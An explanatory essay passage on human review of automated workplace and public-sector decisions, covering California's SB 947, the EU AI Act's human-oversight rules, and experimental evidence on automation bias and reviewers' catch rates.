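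The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and its allies complained that SB 7 treated any system that merely "assists" a decision as risky, even one that only drew up a schedule. They warned that workers might "correct" every record of a late arrival, and opposed including contractors, for whom customer ratings may be the only measure of performance. Before the bill passed, the Assembly removed the right to correct data and the right of individual workers to sue. After the veto, CalChamber (2025) called for a "thoughtful, targeted approach".

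It did not regard SB 947 as that approach. In June 2026 its coalition told the Assembly committee that the new bill still regulated low-risk uses, undid many of the concessions made in SB 7 and would expose small firms to costly lawsuits. Later amendments met some of these objections by removing contractors, the independent investigation and a ban on using predictions of workers' behaviour in employment decisions. In September the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) repeated the complaint about low-risk uses. That complaint is weaker against the final text, because an employer that uses software only to draw up schedules has no duty to review its output or send a notice. The act does forbid all employers to use such software to break labour or civil rights law, or to infer protected characteristics such as pregnancy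 or disability.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both bills. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said "Bosses should have souls" when SB 7 passed, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *CA Legislature OKs McNerney's No Robo Bosses Act*. In a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill, Gonzalez (2025) wrote that the reviewer would have to provide corroborating evidence, but the final text required only a review of whatever other information existed.

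In support of SB 947, the unions and their allies cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a careers website, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, including raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers let it make final decisions without human input. The figures combine several kinds of decision, so they do not show how often AI dismisses workers without human input. In a June statement, the coalition praised the bill for requiring "independent corroboration", and the unions continued to support it after the word "independent" was removed.

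### When an employer relies "primarily" on software

The duties to corroborate, notify and describe the data all depend on whether the employer relied primarily on the system, but the act does not define "primarily", and neither did SB 7. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, observed in *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* that nobody had explained the difference between relying solely on a system and relying primarily on it. The difference between relying primarily on a system and relying on it less matters more to an employer, because an employer that relies on it less has no duty to corroborate anything.

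Suppose the warehouse dismisses the picker after a supervisor also complains of unreliability. The warehouse could describe the software as one factor among several. But if the supervisor formed that opinion from a dashboard that displayed the absence report every morning, both reasons rest on the same report. A court could sensibly ask whether the warehouse would have dismissed the picker without the report, though the act does not prescribe this test.

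The act does help the worker with proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. The Amsterdam appeal court similarly required Uber to support its account of human review with evidence. The provision is awkwardly drafted. It refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the act refers to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" is left over from earlier versions that covered gig workers. An employer might argue that the provision does not apply to dismissals, but that argument looks weak because the same sentence ends by mentioning a "termination decision".

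A more serious problem is that the worker must first find out that the employer used software. The employer sends the notice only if it accepts that it relied primarily on the system. SB 7's advance notice would have told the picker months earlier that the warehouse had such a system and which decisions it could affect. Newsom had some reason to call that requirement unfocused, since it also applied to scheduling software. A shorter notice, limited to systems used in discipline and dismissal, would have answered much of his objection and made the rest of SB 947 easier to enforce.

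The act also sets no qualifications for the reviewer. CDF Labor Law advises employers to use a trained decision-maker and to document each review, but the act requires neither. The manager who proposed the dismissal can also corroborate it. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, the act does not explicitly protect a reviewer who often rejects the software's output, though the ban on retaliation covers employees who help to enforce the act and might extend to a reviewer.

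### Who enforces it

The Labor Commissioner, a state official, can investigate complaints, issue citations, order temporary relief and go to court. Public prosecutors, including the state attorney general and local district attorneys, can also sue. An employer pays a civil penalty of $500 per violation, so forty unlawful dismissals would cost $20,000 if each counted as one violation. Courts can add punitive damages and lawyers' fees. CDF Labor Law expects the commissioner to be able to order reinstatement, which would be worth far more to the picker than the penalty.

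The act gives employees no right of their own to sue, but they may be able to use California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf. A worker-side critique, *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions*, points out that such a suit would not compensate them for lost wages or distress. An employee dismissed for taking protected leave could still seek lost wages under the law on leave, but one dismissed because of an ordinary software error might have no such claim.

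Much therefore depends on the commissioner, who may enforce SB 947 but does not have to. When legislators considered SB 7, the commissioner's office estimated that enforcement would cost at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year after that. According to the Senate's analysis, the office would need more money to handle "more than a few dozen" complaints a year, in a state with nearly 17 million wage and salary workers. SB 947 should produce fewer complaints because it is narrower, but even one large employer could generate a few dozen.

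The act does not apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives it, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. A strong union could use this exemption to obtain a better-trained reviewer or a right of appeal. However, the act does not specify how much protection the agreement must provide, so a weak union could accept less than the act offers.

### The privacy agency, Colorado and Congress

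The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules, which Newsom relied on when he vetoed SB 7, set a clearer standard for the reviewer. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using automated technology for significant decisions, including dismissals, have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for that technology. Those requirements don't apply if a human involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules cover contractors as well as employees, but only at businesses large enough to fall under the state's consumer privacy law. SB 947 leaves them in force. Newsom had wanted to assess how well the rules worked before adding a new law, but he signed SB 947 three months before the 2027 compliance deadline.

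A company can avoid the privacy agency's requirements on automated decisions by appointing a competent reviewer, much as a platform can avoid Article 22. SB 947 instead requires a company that relies primarily on software to have a reviewer, but allows it to choose one who knows little about the system. A large employer that wants to satisfy both sets of rules would do best to apply the agency's standard to every dismissal. California has taken a similar approach to medicine in AB 1979, which prohibits hospitals and clinics from replacing a licensed professional's judgement with AI.

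Colorado's SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces the state's broader 2024 AI law, which never took effect. It puts human review after the decision. Someone who receives an adverse result from an automated system, in employment or several other fields, can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, as far as that is commercially reasonable. A rejected job applicant can use this right, whereas SB 947 does not cover hiring. But a dismissed picker in Colorado would have to request the review after losing the job.

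Congress has not passed the No Robot Bosses Act. A version introduced in the Senate in 2023 would have prohibited employers from relying exclusively on automated systems in employment decisions and required training for the people who operate the systems and human oversight of the output. Lawmakers recently reintroduced the bill with an express right for individuals to sue.

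## The EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight

California's law addresses the employer, but a manager who has to corroborate a score can do little if the software displays only the score. The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, places duties on both the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs.

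*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider of warehouse software might build a screen that displays the scan records behind each flag, and state in the instructions that a manager must read them before acting. The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, so software that sends dismissal notices by itself needs stronger controls than software that only drafts them.

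### Which workplace systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In employment, they include recruiting and selecting people; deciding on promotion, dismissal or the terms of work; allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits; and monitoring or evaluating workers. The provider's intended purpose determines whether a system falls on the list. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding such uses in its terms if its marketing promotes them.

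The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret these categories. They would classify as high-risk a system that withholds delivery slots from workers who respond slowly, but not one that assigns work by distance or to people with a forklift permit. Systems that monitor workers would be included even if the monitoring has no effect on pay or hours. The guidelines would exclude a tool that warns only the worker, not the employer, about a possible mistake.

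Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list, because the system's purpose remains the same. By contrast, a company can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR and the California privacy agency's rules by having a person make the decision. The European Commission's *Employment* includes the example of a tool that ranks job applicants for recruiters. The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision.

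Some systems on the list can still escape. The Act's text, in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm because it performs one of four limited kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's finished assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
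- a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission reads the fourth exemption, for preparatory tasks, narrowly. Otherwise, a provider could exempt almost any recommendation by describing it as preparation for a manager's decision. A preparatory task must come before the assessment and may supply only general input, such as the legal provisions that apply to a case. Software that recommends an outcome or evaluates the individual does not qualify. A provider also cannot avoid the rule by dividing a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess their combined effect.

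The Commission's example of a permissible preparatory task is software that compiles the hours employees enter into a monthly attendance report for managers. If the same software labelled someone "chronically absent", it would be evaluating that person and would lose the exemption. It would probably also be profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate a person's reliability or work performance, for example. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The distinction is sensible, though a plain list of absences can also mislead a manager who does not know about a worker's approved leave.

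Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning before they sell the system, show it to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration in 2025, but the law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Parliament and the member states kept it after the EU's data protection bodies objected. Without it, authorities would have had no list of the systems that providers had exempted.

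### Five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It does not prescribe features, so the provider has to work out which ones each ability requires. Recruitment software that ranks applicants is a useful test case.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. The provider has to test the software, describe where it performs badly and give the recruiter a way to see malfunctions, such as an alert when the share of rejected applicants suddenly rises. That may be difficult if the software relies on another company's language model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into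 questions about such a system. They warn that the maker of the recruitment software may lack technical information about the underlying model and so be unable to fully explain the system to the employer, who then struggles to oversee it.

The system must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A provider might meet this requirement with training material and an on-screen warning. It could go further and hide the ranking until the recruiter has recorded a first opinion. This provision does not require that step, but experiments on human reviewers give reason to doubt that awareness is enough.

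Interpreting the output correctly is a separate ability. A score of 72 could mean that an applicant matches 72% of the listed requirements or ranks above 72% of the other applicants. The provider must explain which it is, and should let the recruiter see what raised or lowered the score.

Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case. A recruiter who uses software to rank applicants therefore needs a way to invite someone it ranked three-hundredth. An "override" button beside the top fifty names is of little use if the software archives everyone else where the recruiter cannot find them.

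Finally, people must be able to intervene or stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. In recruitment, a safe halt might hold back rejection letters that the software has written but not sent, because stopping only the ranking would still let them go out.

### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay.

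These conditions are stricter than California's, which let an employer choose any reviewer. The EU's 2026 amendments kept them, so an employer still cannot assign an untrained person to oversee a high-risk system. The amendments did relax a more general duty. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, and now must take measures to support that knowledge.

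An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. It must also tell job applicants, and anyone else about whom the system helps to make decisions, that the system is in use. This duty resembles the advance notice requirement in SB 7, which Governor Newsom rejected, but it covers only high-risk systems. The Act gives workers no veto, but it lets member states and collective agreements protect them better, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

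An employer may also become a provider. A company that configures a general-purpose chatbot to rank its job applicants could give the model a new intended purpose, and would then have to meet the provider's design duties as well.

### A hospital roster

Suppose a software company sells a new rostering system to a hospital in 2028. The system scores nurses on punctuality, managers' ratings and how often they accept extra shifts. It ranks them for each shift and drafts the ward's weekly roster. The system closely resembles a scheduler for shops and warehouses that the European Commission classifies as high-risk, and no exemption applies because it evaluates individual nurses.

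In tests, the company finds that scores are unreliable for anyone who has worked fewer than twenty shifts in three months, and that the system treats every declined shift as unwillingness, whatever the reason. The company describes both faults in its instructions, which require a ward supervisor to check the roster before publication. The screen flags scores based on little data and links each score to the nurse's history. The supervisor can change a shift, write the roster by hand or halt publication, which leaves the previous roster in place.

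The hospital gives the job to a supervisor who has run the ward for six years. It provides training and two free hours every Thursday, and confirms in writing that the supervisor may change any shift without asking a superior. It tells the nurses and their representatives about the system before switching it on.

One Thursday, the draft gives a nurse two shifts instead of the usual four. The score is marked for sparse data, so the supervisor opens the history and finds nine declined shifts, all from a period of sick leave. The supervisor restores the two missing shifts and records the reason. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum that the Commission hosts, sets a further test for such records, which is whether an organisation could show six months later what the person saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation and whether intervention was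 possible. With such records, the hospital might discover that the software penalises everyone who returns from sick leave and have to suspend it.

Suppose a busy hospital supervisor publishes the software's draft roster unread. The software provider has met its duty under Article 14, since the supervisor could have overridden the roster. The hospital has probably breached Article 26, but only because the provider's instructions required a check. If they had recommended "appropriate supervision", the breach would be much harder to establish. Much of the protection therefore depends on the provider's wording, and a provider has a commercial reason to keep it vague, because a system that takes up two hours of a supervisor's week costs more to run.

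Article 14 also does not specify what happens if nobody looks at the roster by Thursday night. The software could wait for approval (level 5 on the ten-step scale of automation) or publish automatically (level 6). A regulator might consider automatic publication out of proportion to the risk, but the Act does not expressly forbid it.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 does specify the default for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. Suppose a stadium may lawfully use such a system to find banned visitors. It may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed the identification. If one of them disagrees or is absent, the stadium may not use the match to turn the visitor away.

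The strictest decision point in the Act's oversight rules is the requirement that at least two people separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. Separate review matters because a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match may simply agree. But EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A mistaken match in those settings could lead to an arrest, so the exception can remove the second reviewer from some of the highest-stakes cases.

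Under Article 26, police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect need authorisation from a judicial or similar authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for an initial identification based on objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it.

### The postponement

The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it entered into force six days earlier. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment and rostering software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation also removed machinery from the Act's direct application.

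The preamble to the amendment postponing the Act's deadlines attributes the change to delays in preparing technical standards and appointing national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that industry groups also complained that makers of regulated products would have to satisfy two sets of rules. The Commission had wanted to tie the new deadlines to the completion of the standards, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

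The sixteen-month postponement also affects which systems must comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that stand-alone systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a recruitment system sold before the deadline "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this a loophole and warned that it rewards companies for selling their riskiest systems early.

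If a private hospital buys its rostering system in November 2027 instead of 2028, its nurses may never benefit from Articles 14 and 26. A public hospital that counts as a public authority would have to comply by August 2030. Because software changes often, much will depend on whether regulators treat an ordinary update as a substantial modification. The lack of standards was a good reason to give providers more time, but it is not a reason to keep older systems exempt once the standards exist, especially as lawmakers expect public authorities to make theirs comply.

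### The power to override and the duty to look

Lawyers' main criticism of Article 14 is that it requires that a person can override the system but, outside biometric identification, does not require anyone to examine each case, so a hospital roster can go unread. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, adds that a regulator can hardly verify a person's ability to override the system. An inspector can confirm that a hospital appointed and trained a supervisor, but not that the supervisor would recognise a bad roster. Supervisors also lose this skill when the system works well, much as Bainbridge observed of industrial operators.

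Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, would rely on contracts instead. A provider would promise to pay if its system failed and the human backup did not correct the failure. Only a provider with capable people could afford to make a large promise, so a large promise would be evidence of their ability, which an inspection cannot provide. The argument rests on a mathematical model and depends on courts enforcing payments larger than the customer's actual loss, which some countries' courts will not do. The payment would also go to the hospital as the customer, and the nurse who lost two shifts would get nothing.

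*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier, criticises the Act for making the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system. An on-screen warning, for example, does not help a supervisor who has ten minutes to check six wards. The employer's duty to give overseers "support" might cover that supervisor's workload, but the Act does not define "support". *The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts human oversight as a necessary safeguard but disputes the Act's assumptions about human judgement, the knowledge available to overseers and the responsibility of institutions.

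The Act's approach is defensible because it covers systems as different as exam-grading software and electricity controls, and a duty to examine every output would be impossible to meet for some systems and would lead to hurried approvals for others. The Act also requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", with measures in proportion to the risk. A regulator could use that wording to demand a check of each dismissal but accept spot checks of a roster. However, nobody will know how far regulators or courts will go until the duties apply.

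Before lawmakers finished the Act, Laux (2023) had already proposed a more ambitious response in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. The paper starts from evidence that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. Democracies face a similar problem with officials and address it by building distrust into their institutions through elections, courts and limited powers, which gives people better reason to trust those institutions. Laux derives six principles for human oversight from this idea: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

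In the hospital, these principles might mean that the supervisor holds the role for a fixed term and gives reasons for accepting a disputed roster as well as for changing one. A second person would help decide contested cases. The manager who bought the software would not also judge its performance, nurses could challenge a roster before someone independent, and the hospital would publish how often supervisors overrode the system. The Act's two-person check for face matches already applies the principle of collective decisions, and the logs and notices in Article 26 provide some transparency. The Act does not require ordinary employers to adopt the other measures. They would suit recruitment or dismissal at a large company better than a weekly roster on a small ward, where they could take more time than the rostering itself.

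*From human in the loop to institutional oversight* argues that judges who use AI systems may lack full control over them and should not be solely responsible for supervising them. It proposes that dedicated oversight bodies share this responsibility and take part in designing the systems and reviewing their use. Employers could adapt this by having a joint committee of managers and workers' representatives examine the pattern of decisions, which no single supervisor can see.

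Technical standards could turn some of these ideas into requirements. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Many of the standards were still being developed when the postponement took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to draw on research into automation bias. This could give a regulator something more specific to test than awareness of the bias.

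The Commission's guidelines are also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems are high-risk, and the Commission published its non-binding draft in May. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. That version will cover only classification, and Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that guidance on the duties is still to come. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has meanwhile issued its own advice on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. Most providers of workplace systems will have to judge their own compliance, because the Act does not require an outside body to inspect recruitment or rostering software before it goes on sale.

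## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A hospital supervisor who can override rosters helps the nurses only by recognising the bad ones and leaving the good ones alone. Two rates describe how well a reviewer does this. The catch rate is the share of a system's wrong recommendations that the reviewer overturns, and the false-overturn rate is the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer overturns.

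### The arithmetic of review

Suppose warehouse software makes 1,000 recommendations about workers, and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. The manager who reviews them catches 60% of the wrong ones, correcting 30 errors and missing 20. But the manager also overturns 3% of the 950 right ones, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The warehouse ends up with an average of 48.5 errors, 1.5 fewer than without the review.

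Call the system's error rate e, the catch rate c and the false-overturn rate f. Review removes c × e of the errors and adds f × (1 − e), so it improves the results only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

For this manager the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.0285. Equivalently, c/f must exceed (1 − e)/e, the odds that a recommendation is right. The manager's c/f is 20, meaning the manager is 20 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. When 5% of recommendations are wrong, the odds are 19 to 1, so the manager slightly reduces errors. When 1% are wrong, the odds are 99 to 1, and the same manager more than triples the number of errors.

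| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors the manager corrects | Errors the manager adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 27 | 67 |
| 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 29.7 | 33.7 |

The manager's review fixes as many mistakes as it introduces when about 4.8% of recommendations are wrong. Below that rate, the warehouse would make fewer mistakes by following every recommendation. Telling the manager to be stricter may not help, because a person who distrusts everything also overturns more correct recommendations.

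The calculation assumes that overturning a wrong recommendation produces the right decision, which is true of a yes-or-no question but not of a choice among many answers. It also assumes that all errors are equally bad. Suppose instead that all 1,000 recommendations are to dismiss someone, that 1% are wrong, and that a wrongful dismissal is ten times as bad as keeping a worker whom the warehouse had good reason to dismiss. The manager prevents six wrongful dismissals, which are as bad as mistakenly keeping 60 workers, and mistakenly keeps 29.7. Review is then worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors. The case for a human decision point is therefore strongest where a wrong action does grave harm and a wrong refusal does little.

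### Clinicians reading scans

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked forty clinicians from twenty hospitals to diagnose tears of a knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, with a two-week break between. The researchers randomised which came first. Accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it.

The clinicians still made 290 mistakes in the 8,000 readings with AI. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had diagnosed the same scan correctly without AI but switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis. The researchers attribute those mistakes to automation bias. Such mistakes occurred in 1.7% of all readings, while clinicians replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's correct one in 10.4%.

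Both rates can be calculated from the published breakdown. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings. The clinicians reached the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of those, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's correct diagnoses. Together, the clinicians and the AI got 3.6% of readings wrong, fewer than either did alone. If both rates stayed the same, these clinicians would improve on an AI as long as it was wrong in more than about 1% of readings.

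The clinicians still showed automation bias. When the AI was wrong about a scan that a clinician had read correctly alone, the clinician switched to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. The researchers had warned everyone before the test that low-confidence diagnoses were unreliable, and the screen showed the AI's confidence in each diagnosis. Yet clinicians made the same error as the AI most often when its confidence was only 25%. The twenty clinicians interviewed afterwards all denied that the AI had misled them. This is a bad sign for Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, which relies on overseers being aware of automation bias.

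The experiment involved no patients, and the clinicians answered only one question about each knee. Some of the 132 mistakes may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since a person who reads a difficult scan twice will sometimes give different answers. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

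Experience partly protected reviewers in both experiments. In the knee study, senior specialists made an average of 1.6 errors each by following the AI, compared with 4.5 for clinicians without training in sports medicine. The mammogram figures may overstate the danger in a clinic, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. The Swedish screening trial, by contrast, followed real patients.

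### Checking figures for pay

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that reviewers take mental shortcuts. As the report says, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, but the full results are more complicated.

In that experiment, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bias in the Loop*, online workers in the United States looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI but actually written by the researchers, and the worker had to judge whether it was correct. Everyone checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those seven had wrong figures. A randomly chosen half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the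 others only had to reject it.

Workers who had to type in a value let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so the extra effort lowered both the catch rate and the false-overturn rate. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for who the workers were. Making people less likely to disagree might be harmless, or even useful, with a system that is almost always right, but it would be dangerous where a single missed error could lose someone their job.

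Some real offices also make disagreeing with an AI tool extra work. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) analyses possible failures of Avola, a tool that recommends whether people are eligible for benefits. The official description stresses that a caseworker has the final say, but a participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the description could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and may have to justify any departure from the tool's recommendation in writing, which quality assurance staff then check. The analysis identifies a hazard but does not measure how often caseworkers override Avola. Still, if typing one number makes people less willing to disagree, having to write a justification that others will check could well do so too.

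The emissions experiment also showed that people are better at catching some errors than others. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. One figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing a technical distinction, and just 21% of workers accepted it. The same problem could arise with the California picker whom software labels "chronically absent". It is easier to check eleven dates against a timecard than to judge whether approved leave should count as absence.

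More than half of the figures that counted were wrong, so even reviewers who rejected many correct ones could improve on the supposed AI. If a system were wrong 5% of the time, reviewers who caught 82% of its errors would fix more errors than they introduced only if they overturned fewer than about 4% of its correct outputs.

Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. This finding is based on fewer than half of the participants, because only 1,230 completed the attitude survey.

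Experiments with online workers may exaggerate automation bias, because little depends on their answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Some other studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find the bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. The knee and mammogram studies show, however, that expertise does not remove the bias.

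People can also trust a system too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment with 373 participants, people wrongly rejected confident AI judgements that accused someone. All of them correctly recalled the model's accuracy after the task, so they did not reject its judgements because they were unaware of its record. A manager reviewing fraud flags might make the same mistake out of reluctance to accuse someone.

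### Hiring, parole and child protection

Outside medicine, researchers often lack a correct answer to compare decisions with, so many measure fairness instead. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search over 180,000 CVs for suitable candidates. Since 2023, a recommender system has first offered them a list of candidates, which they may ignore. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies to see whether men and women with suitable qualifications had similar chances of selection. Recruiters alone produced fairer lists than the AI alone, but the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

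Recruiters chose when to look at the suggestions, often according to how difficult the vacancy seemed, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. The portal also hides names, photographs and gender from recruiters, which many employers do not do. Still, because the Danish recruiters went back to the database, they could find good applicants whom the software had left off its shortlist. Recruiters who only approve or reject the names on a shortlist cannot correct such omissions. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of advice from automated systems in hiring, distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not point it out, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice.

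*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people without legal expertise granted or refused parole to fictional candidates. Participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. With the chart, they showed less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone. But the chart improved fairness only marginally over the recommendations alone. The researchers had balanced the recommendations, so following them could have reduced bias without any chart. They had also generated the bias figures at random. The experiment therefore shows that a warning can change people's decisions, but not that people can tell when a real system is biased.

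*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide within minutes which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 predicting a child's risk of entering foster care. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose team had access to the score, though the teams investigated no more families overall.

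The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it spared them a search through the family's history and left more time to consider the current allegation and what had changed at home. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They had to model that comparison because legal and practical constraints prevented them from letting the algorithm decide any cases by itself. The trial is strong evidence for giving professionals a score, but weaker evidence for the arrangement in most oversight laws, in which software proposes an outcome and a person checks it.

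### Green's critique and the 2024 meta-analysis

These results support part of an earlier argument by the scholar Ben Green but make another part look too sweeping. In 2022 Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that people could not perform the oversight the policies expected, so the policies gave faulty algorithms unearned legitimacy. Instead of assuming that a reviewer would help, Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight worked and submit that evidence for public approval before adopting an algorithm.

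Two years later, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the human, and to fall short when it was the AI. This pattern is to be expected, because a more accurate system leaves a reviewer fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly change.

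Later work mostly fits the pattern. Grimon and Mills attribute their result partly to the social workers having information that the algorithm lacked. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation of clinical decisions, found that withholding doubtful predictions helped when the human was more accurate than the AI, while showing every prediction worked better when the AI was more accurate. Green's claim is wrong if it means that reviewers cannot help, since the knee specialists did help and the social workers probably did too.

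Green's demand for evidence has held up better. A reviewer's catch rate depends on the task, the screen and the type of error, so a good result with knee scans is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch errors in dismissals. The rate may also change as the system improves. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they received higher-quality AI. If better software makes reviewers less attentive, they catch a smaller share of its errors, even though it makes fewer. Neither the labour laws described so far nor the EU AI Act expressly requires an employer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

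### Approving what an agent does

Many office workers now face a faster kind of review. An AI agent can book a trip or turn scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, taking dozens of steps with the worker's own files and accounts. The program that runs the agent forbids some actions, allows others automatically, and pauses for the worker's permission before the rest. Only these permission requests create a human decision point, at level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation.

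In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six agents for programmers, who are the largest group of agent users so far, and found different limits on file access. Some agents ask before they change a file in the current project, while others change it freely. For files elsewhere on the computer, the default settings range from full access to a ban.

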